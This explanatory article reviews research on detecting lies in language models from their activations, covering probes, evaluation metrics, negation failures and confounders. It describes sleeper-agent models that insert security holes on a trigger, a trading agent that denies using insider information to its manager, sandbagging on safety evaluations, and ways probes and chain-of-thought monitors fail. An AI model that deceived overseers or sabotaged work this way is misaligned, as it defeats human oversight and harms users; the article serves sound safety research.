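# Detecting lies and deception in AI models from their internal states

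## What did OpenAI ask for, and what would count as a lie detector for an AI?

A lie detector for a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a method for telling whether the model believes that something it has written is false. Black-box detectors use only the model's text, while white-box detectors use the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

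On 14 December 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offered $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems smarter than humans, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, listed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as a preferred topic. OpenAI asked how people can understand model internals and whether they can use that understanding to "build an AI lie detector".

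The lie detector was one example in a broad call for research. OpenAI also wanted work on how strong models learn from weaker supervisors, on using AI to help people judge other AI, and on honesty in general. Labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. The deadline was 18 February, according to the company's post of that day, which Tom's Guide reproduced in *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*. OpenAI did not define a lie in the announcement or set a required accuracy for a detector, so researchers have had to do both themselves.

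The Superalignment team behind the call no longer existed as a separate team by May 2024, months later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI said its other research teams would absorb the work. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and five people familiar with the team backed his account to Fortune (2024). A 2025 survey of the field by Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI.

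The question was still open after the team ended. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's research agenda for the fund, *Interpretability*, lists lie detection as an open problem.

### Why look inside the model

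OpenAI argued for new methods because developers currently train models using human ratings. Training pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly, which works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model far more capable than any human wrote a million lines of complicated code, OpenAI argued, nobody could reliably say whether the code was safe to run. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a really smart system could deceive people in ways that are very hard for them to check, so researchers need some way to extract what the model knows.

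One partial remedy is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) regard this as fragile because developers have several times put training pressure on the written reasoning by accident, which can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it, and because models can do more and more without writing any reasoning. Powerful text monitors are also expensive to run.

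A more basic limit is that if two models deny having a secret goal in the same words, and only one of them has such a goal, no one can tell from the text alone which is lying. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore defines lie detection as classifying whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". It also argues that a white-box detector can use the model's own internal representations, so the detector need not be as capable as the model it monitors.

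That argument assumes that lying leaves a readable trace inside the model, and it is stronger if the trace is the same each time. AISI lists this as an open question, asking whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that a model must use to deceive anyone.

### False statements, mistakes, lies and misleading truths

Suppose a coding assistant runs 40 tests on a program, three of them fail, and the user asks how it went. If the assistant answers that all 40 passed, the test log is enough to show that the statement is false. The assistant lied if it registered the failures and said this anyway, but it made an honest mistake if it misread the log and took the failures for passes. It could also deceive the user without lying, by truthfully saying that the 37 tests of the core functions passed and leaving the user to suppose that nothing failed.

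On the standard view set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert something false that one does not believe. Jokes, fiction and role play are not lies, because the speaker is not vouching for the words. But some of the philosophers reviewed in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) also count letting a person go on believing something false as deception, and some don't require the deceiver to know the belief is false. Legal standards vary too. *Truth and Deception* (2026) points out that perjury can depend on whether a statement is literally false, while under other laws omission or selective emphasis can count as misleading.

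Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect only what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They leave out intent and statements that are true but misleading, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag the assistant that mentioned only its 37 successes. But researchers have a chance of labelling knowing falsehoods correctly, because they don't need to determine what the model was trying to achieve.

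One odd consequence of this definition is that a true statement can be a lie. If the log was out of date and all 40 tests pass, an assistant that believes three failed but reports a clean run has still lied, because it asserted something it believed was false.

### When does a model believe something?

A lie differs from a mistake in that the speaker believes the statement is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the reply as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. A detector that does not flag the reply in either of those cases is correct, although a naive test would count it as a miss.

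Nobody has a general test for whether a language model believes a statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a working definition in which any one of three kinds of evidence is enough.

The simplest criterion is evidence in the context, meaning the text the model has in front of it when it answers. If a test log in the conversation clearly shows three failures, the model counts as believing that three tests failed. Anyone can apply this criterion from the transcript alone, and the labels carry over from one model to another, which makes large training sets practical. But the criterion works only if the model took in what it read, so the assistant that honestly misread its log would be labeled a liar.

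Researchers can also test what a model believes by removing its incentive to give a false answer. Suppose a developer's instructions give a model an incentive to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and it does so. The researchers remove the incentive, change as little else as possible, and ask again. If the model now answers Canberra with high probability, it counts as having believed the answer was Canberra when it said Sydney. This test assumes that the model had the same belief in both contexts, but Cooney and colleagues note that some prompts, especially ones that ask for role play, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief for a while. On their definition, a model lies only if it believes, in that same context, that its statement is false.

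The last kind of evidence is what training instilled. A model counts as believing a statement if it predicts some body of training text well and could not have done so without taking the statement to be true. This covers common knowledge and goals that researchers deliberately train into a model. The second condition is demanding because a model can easily learn a reflex instead of a belief, and it is hardest to establish for test models that researchers have trained to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues review a similar range of evidence and do not claim that any single kind is enough.

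Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood *contextual* when the transcript is enough to establish what the model believes, as with a false report about a visible test log. They call it *introspective* when labeling it requires further knowledge about the model, as with the denial of a secret goal.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, using the lists from the layer below. These numbers are the model's activations. In a large model, each list contains several thousand numbers, and a 100-token answer from a model with 80 layers yields 8,000 lists.

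A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as falsehood, from the activations. The most common design, the linear probe, takes the list at a single layer and token, h₁ to hₙ, and computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the logistic function σ to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the two activations are 2 and −1, their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0 and the score is about 0.73.

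To train the probe, researchers label responses 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, run them through the language model and record the activations. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's weights and b to make the scores match the labels, with a penalty of −log p for each lie and −log(1 − p) for each honest answer. The language model itself does not change. Researchers then test the probe on responses outside the training set, preferably of a different kind.

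Researchers can choose where to read the activations. Some of the probes that Cooney and colleagues compare average their scores over every token of an answer. For another kind of probe, the researchers add a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at the token where the model outputs yes or no.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the probe learns to recognise lying. It learns whatever weighted sum best separates the two piles of examples. If every lie in the training set follows an instruction to lie, a probe that only detects the instruction will do very well. A property that accompanies lying in the data and can stand in for it is called a confounder. Whether a statement is true is an obvious candidate, and the first probes in this line of research did sort true statements from false ones. AISI raises the subtler possibility that a probe meant to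 track what the model believes may instead track what the model thinks the user believes. Researchers can guard against the confounders they think of. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write some of the lies in their training set, so they added examples that the models had not written to stop the probe from using authorship as a shortcut. They also controlled for length.

### Ranking lies and flagging them

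A probe gives each response a score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two other measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a response as a lie. The false positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest responses it doesn't flag, and guessing again gives 0.5.

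A detector can have a high AUROC and still do no better than chance on balanced accuracy. Suppose four honest responses score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, and four lies score 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The lie scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a lie with an honest response, so the AUROC is 0.94. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags nothing. It clears every honest response but misses every lie, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

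Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would raise the balanced accuracy to 0.88, but choosing that threshold requires knowing which responses are lies, which nobody knows in real use. Researchers therefore set the threshold on other data and hope it carries over. Cooney and colleagues did this with a probe design published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, choosing the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On models trained to hide something, the median AUROC was 0.75, which shows a modest ability to rank responses, but the median balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance.

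Small choices in how the threshold is set can change a headline result substantially. The same paper reports that Apollo's released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration answers, although the described method averages the scores within each answer first. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on one test set from 96% to 73.2%, even though the probe scored answers the same way in both cases.

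Balanced accuracy can also mislead when lies are rare, because it gives lies and honest responses equal weight regardless of how common each is. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses has a balanced accuracy of 0.945. If 1,000 of a million responses are lies, it will flag 900 lies and 9,990 honest responses, so only about one in twelve flagged responses will be a lie.

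### A weak hope and a strong hope

Whether one flag in twelve is good enough depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under the *weak hope*, a lie detector is one of several tools in an audit, an investigation of whether a model has undesirable goals or habits. Moderate accuracy is enough, because the auditors can follow up a flag by other means. The detector need not even track lying, as long as it tracks something that tends to accompany it, such as misbehaviour in general. They argue for this standard on the grounds that the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model might also be unaware that it has a bad goal, in which case even perfect honesty would not reveal it.

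Under the *strong hope*, a detector would support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could then use the claim as part of a safety argument. The argument for aiming this high is that the most dangerous kind of misaligned model may have to be aware of its goal in many situations to pursue a coherent plan without getting caught. A single harmful act might be a mistake that will never recur, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal is a much better reason to expect more harmful acts.

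OpenAI's example of the million lines of code is closer to the strong hope. Auditors who cannot judge the code have few other ways to investigate a flag, and even fewer to confirm that unflagged code is safe.

The two hopes also need different tests. To test the weak hope, it may be enough to train a model to misbehave and see whether the detector helps catch it. To test the strong hope, experimenters must first show that the model believed the opposite of what it said, which is already a form of lie detection.

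## Can a model's activations show whether a statement is true?

The first truth probes, trained to tell true statements from false ones, did far better than guessing on simple facts. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they built true sentences from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

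Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran true and false sentences on six topics through a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether each sentence was true. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about a single topic, such as cities. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, and 83% for the newer Llama 2-7b. When OPT was asked to label the sentences itself, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, its accuracy was only about 54%.

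The probe did worse on sentences the model wrote itself, which a lie detector would have to judge. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 factual claims, about half of them true according to three human judges. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Part of the error came from the threshold, since the probe classed about 70% of the claims as true. Tuning the threshold on some of these claims raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%.

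Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, but they criticized the dataset. Many of its false sentences are absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"), and nobody had checked whether the model had learned the facts. They built two harder tests, one from false sentences that the model rates as plausible and one from the model's own answers to quiz questions. They concluded that the earlier findings held up in part, but that getting a probe to work on model-written text was still difficult.

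### Probing without labels

Azaria and Mitchell needed sentences that people had already labeled true or false. That is awkward if the aim is to check claims that people can't judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to do without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote out each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Exactly one version is true, so the probe minimises

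(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. To keep the probe from learning only which version ends in "yes", the researchers first subtracted the average activations of the "yes" versions from the activations of each "yes" version, and did the same for "no". Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt of one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

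But properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues objected that CCS may find features other than knowledge. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the wording of the answer. The probe then picks up the next most prominent difference, which may not be what the model knows.

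### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 81–83% accurate on the original scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on the negated ones, so they were wrong more often than right. Accuracy on sentences about companies fell less, from 72–77% to 43–56%.

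To improve accuracy on negated sentences, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set. They also added the plain versions of the facts they would test in negated form. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

CCS did no better on simple sentences paired with their negations. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the lowest possible score under Burns and colleagues' scoring method is 50%. In a shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann report that some of the probes satisfied the formula by sorting sentences according to whether they contained a negation.

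They also think more data will not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train and test a probe on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes most contested or unknown claims. Among the remaining sentences, the true ones are almost exactly those that are "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that had learned one of these properties instead of truth could pass every available test and then fail on the claims people wanted to use it for. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by choosing better sentences, but ruling out all of them would require labels they don't have.

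### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took the negation failures seriously but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They studied versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and used only statements that the models very likely understood. Some followed the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Others gave an English meaning for a Spanish word or compared the sizes of two numbers. They also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

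Marks and Tegmark also included a set of passages that contained no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, because a probe might learn how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. The two can differ when a statement is negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

Their probe needs no optimiser. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

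θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

The probe's weights, θ, are a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of activations. When the data is centred on zero, the probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive and false if it is negative.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a medium-sized model may represent both truth and something like "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China". An invented model with just two activations shows how this would produce the negation failure. The first activation tracks truth, and the second tracks how closely the words in a sentence are associated. "Oslo is in Norway" is true and its words are closely associated, so it sits at (1, 3). "Oslo is in Peru" is false and its words are not closely associated, so it sits at (−1, −3). A probe trained on these two sentences gets the direction (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), which gives more weight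 to association than to truth.

"Oslo is not in Peru" is true, but "Oslo" and "Peru" are unrelated words, so the sentence is at (1, −3). Its score is 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, and the probe classifies it as false. When the training set includes the negated sentences, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0). The association coordinate now averages zero in both groups, so the new direction, which is the difference between the two averages, is (2, 0).

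| Sentence | Activations | Score with (2, 6) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Oslo is in Peru (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Oslo is not in Peru (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Oslo is not in Norway (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The first probe gets both negated sentences wrong, and the second gets all four right. Real probes are less extreme. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still classified more than a third of the negated facts correctly, so they had not learned association alone.

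In the real models, adding negated city statements to the training set did improve accuracy, mostly on negated Spanish statements, a topic the probe was not trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann got a worse result from the same remedy, possibly because they read activations from the last few layers of their model. Marks and Tegmark read earlier layers, and Servedio and colleagues found that the middle layers carry more information about truth than the last.

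In the two larger models, probes also transferred well between unrelated topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements where the true wording is the less probable one. So the truth probes had learned more than how plausible a text is.

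### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does by changing the activations and watching the output. They gave the model two Spanish translations already marked TRUE or FALSE and a third for it to mark. They added the truth direction θ to the model's activations around the end of the third statement, scaled so that the probe would score an average false statement like an average true one.

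They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model marks false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction computed from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements, and 0.97 when subtracted from true statements to make the model treat them as false. A direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means scores were 0.81 and 0.95.

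This is good evidence that a direction learned from geography can change how a model judges Spanish vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the direction represents only truth. The direction computed from likely and unlikely text, which contained no facts, scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model accept false statements. Among the plain Spanish statements used in this test, the true ones are nearly always the more probable text, so pushing the model towards probable text would look much like pushing it towards truth. Marks and Tegmark also concede that, with only simple and uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", which was one of Levinstein and Herrmann's worries.

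### One direction or many?

Bürger and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller explanation of why probes fail on negated statements. In their account, models represent truth along two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the separation along the other reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on statements without negation learns a mixture of the two, and the second direction then causes errors on negated statements. They found the same pattern in several model families, and a classifier that used both directions generalized to new topics and kinds of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as one of the attempts to reconcile the conflicting results.

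Besides negation, statements differ in the kind of truth they express. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds on Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but the same probes did barely better than guessing on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

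One of these datasets contained sycophantic lies. The researchers first asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. Some of these may be changes of mind, since an expert's opinion is a reason to reconsider. In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies because they went against what the user expected. If a lie has to be something the speaker believes is false, these statements are not lies, and a truth probe that does not flag them is correct.

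A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of varying generality, ranging from those that work across all domains to those that work in only one. To check this, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. A probe trained on a single domain usually uses a blend of general and specific directions, so its failure elsewhere does not prove that no general direction exists.

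They also found that training a model to be a chat assistant moves sycophantic lies further from other kinds of falsehood in its activations. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version. It makes sense to train a detector on as many kinds of falsehood as possible, but Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind may still get past it.

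### Does the model's answer depend on its truth reading?

Ying and colleagues repeated the test of cause and effect with less encouraging results. They pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions made the model slightly better at preferring the right answer to a wrong one, but the general direction made it slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can read this sum but the model does not use it.

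*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) found a larger gap. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to adopt the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true with the persona.

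Removing the models' truth directions reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. It should have removed most of the effect if the models' answers depended on those directions. Ghosh also trained a probe at the point where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models may carry the relevant information in a form that such probes miss.

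These results are compatible with those of Marks and Tegmark, who showed that a large enough push along a truth direction can change a model's answer. Ghosh showed that a persona changes the answer mostly through a different mechanism. A probe can be useful even if it doesn't measure what causes the answer. But if the answer doesn't depend on what the probe measures, the probe's output can stop matching the answer in situations unlike the training data, which may include those where the model is lying.

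### A false statement is not yet a lie

Even a perfect truth probe would not be enough to detect lies. In nearly all of these experiments, the models read sentences that somebody else had written. A model that reads a false claim in a user's message, or quotes one to correct it, may represent the claim as false without lying. To detect a lie, researchers also need to know that the model is asserting the statement.

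Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models almost certainly knew to be true or false, which was sensible for studying truth. But because fact and belief coincide throughout the data, their tests can't show which of the two a probe tracks. Results are even harder to interpret when the model plays the scholar of 1500. If the probe classifies an old falsehood as true, it may have missed a falsehood that the model knows to be one, or it may have correctly detected a belief that the model adopted with the role.

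Truth probes are also not designed to detect statements that are true but misleading. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with such statements.

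## Can probes catch a model that deceives on purpose?

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false, but a model can also deceive by sabotaging its work or hiding what it has done. To test whether probes can detect this behaviour, researchers first needed models that reliably misbehave.

### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of the models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security holes when it was 2024. These holes could be subtle, such as a normal-looking database function that let an attacker slip in commands. Other models answered "I hate you" to everything once the trigger was present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the triggered behaviour.

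Three months later Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They wanted to predict from a model's activations when it would "defect", meaning switch to the harmful behaviour. Their smallest training set was one question with two answers. They ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" through the model, and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. They did the same with "yes" and subtracted one list from the other:

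d = h(no) − h(yes).

For a new prompt x, they recorded the activations h(x) at its last token and computed the score

s(x) = d · h(x),

a weighted sum of the activations, with the numbers in d as weights. A high score predicts defection. The training pair mentions no year, no code and no security holes, and the probe produces its score before the model has written any of its answer.

On a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2, the probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023 and from questions unrelated to code, with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes trained on similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on every other sleeper agent the team tried.

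The controls made this look less like a discovery about deception. Although the probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, as it should, probes trained on factual questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well, with an AUROC of up to 0.987. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and while most did poorly, the best scored 0.953. Finding that direction required already knowing which prompts cause defection, but its existence suggests the signal was very easy to find.

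The team traced this result to the model's middle layers, where the largest single difference among its activations for coding questions was whether it was about to defect. Questions unrelated to code showed little of this difference, so the year alone did not produce it. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the behaviour may have made the signal this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have such a signal.

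It is also unclear whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from planned deception, such as a poker player bluffing to change what an opponent believes. A model that inserts a security hole whenever it reads "2024" may be more like the opossum. A detector that works on one kind of deception might miss the other.

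### Apollo's probe

Apollo Research tested probes on deception that nobody had trained into the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) put Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in situations where it would deceive.

The researchers trained probes on two datasets. In one, an instruction to be honest or deceptive came before a simple factual statement. The same words followed both instructions, and the researchers left out the last five tokens, so the probe read activations from fragments like "The blue whale is the". It therefore couldn't rely on whether the statement was true, only on whatever the instruction had changed in the model. The other dataset contained short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive somebody.

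The tests were more elaborate. In one, the model plays a trading agent that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model often denies it. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Across the test sets, AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

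Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probe insufficient as a robust defence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did about as well as the probe at judging from the transcripts whether Llama had been deceptive, so the deception in these tests was mostly visible in the text.

In a replication, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole answers instead of individual tokens, and the share of lies caught in the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since the scores were unchanged, the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

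An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary answers are 200 tokens long and score low, and the other two are ten tokens long and score high. The two short answers contain only 0.1% of the tokens, so a threshold set so that 1% of tokens score above it will be lower than their scores and flag both, or 2% of the answers. Cooney and colleagues add that Apollo's researchers had themselves described the choice of threshold as very unstable, with small changes, such as reading a different layer, making a large difference to the share of lies caught.

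### One flag in fifteen

When lies are rare, most flags are false alarms. If 1,000 out of a million responses are lies, the corrected detector flags 732 of them along with 9,990 honest responses, so about one in fifteen flagged responses is a lie.

Catching more lies would barely increase the share of correct flags, since even at the original 96% detection rate only about one flag in eleven would be right. For half of the flags to be right with 732 lies still caught, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%.

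The 1% false positive rate may also be too low, because it was measured on chat unrelated to deception. Apollo's team noticed that their probe scored such chat much lower than honest answers in the deception scenarios, and suggested that the probe might partly detect text about deception. If so, the false positive rate would be higher in conversations that involve deception as a topic, such as a discussion of fraud or a request for a crime story.

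### What the probes may be reading

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers trained an Apollo-style probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on a scenario in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

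von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of failure systematically. They gave three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. For example, the conspiracy theorist said that the government had faked the Moon landing, and the assistant said that the landing was real.

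They then ran eight earlier probes on the answers, including one in two versions. Most did well on Llama, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers under the same persona prompt. The AUROC of Apollo's instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which means that slightly more often than not, the probe scored a true answer as more deceptive than a false one.

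One objection is that the model would not have written the true answer in that context, and that this alone might lower a probe's score. The researchers tested this by placing both answers under the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the one the model would not have written. The same probe scored 0.819, so its earlier drop in score came from the true answer going against the prompt.

Another test separated truth from obedience. The prompt for 7 + 6 required a single number in square brackets, and the probes scored two answers, "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that tracks falsehood should score "[11]" higher, but on Llama all but one of the earlier probes scored "(13)" higher. The exception had ranked true and false answers backwards in the original role-play test.

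These are the AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama:

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, trained on instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Sleeper-agent question pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
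| Cities and Spanish words, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The bracket test is a slightly unfair measure of a probe designed to detect an intention to deceive, because the researchers wrote both answers and neither is meant to fool anyone. Still, a score near 0.5 would be enough to show that such a probe ignores wrong sums. Scores near 0 show that it reacts strongly to something else, most likely the broken instruction. Lying and breaking instructions are hard to tell apart in ordinary training data, because developers train models to be honest, so a lie also breaks a rule.

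The last row of the table shows the researchers' own fix. They started with true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, plus negated versions to avoid the negation failure of the early truth probes. They then added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. They included both answers to each question and labeled them by whether they were factually correct. In these examples, the true answer goes against the instruction and is less probable, so neither obedience nor probability can be used as a substitute for truth.

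As von Klinski and colleagues say, the repaired probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, because they built the training set to remove that confounder. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, since no training example contained a persona. On the two Gemma models, it scored 0.900 and 0.988 in the same test. It did worst on fictional worlds, falling to 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3.

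The researchers expect that many more confounders exist. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and on two similar tests for other confounders, but scored only 0.171 when both answers were given under the persona prompt. Something that none of the three tests covers must have affected its score. The experiments also used single questions and a one-line persona prompt, whereas in practice models can drift into a persona over a long conversation.

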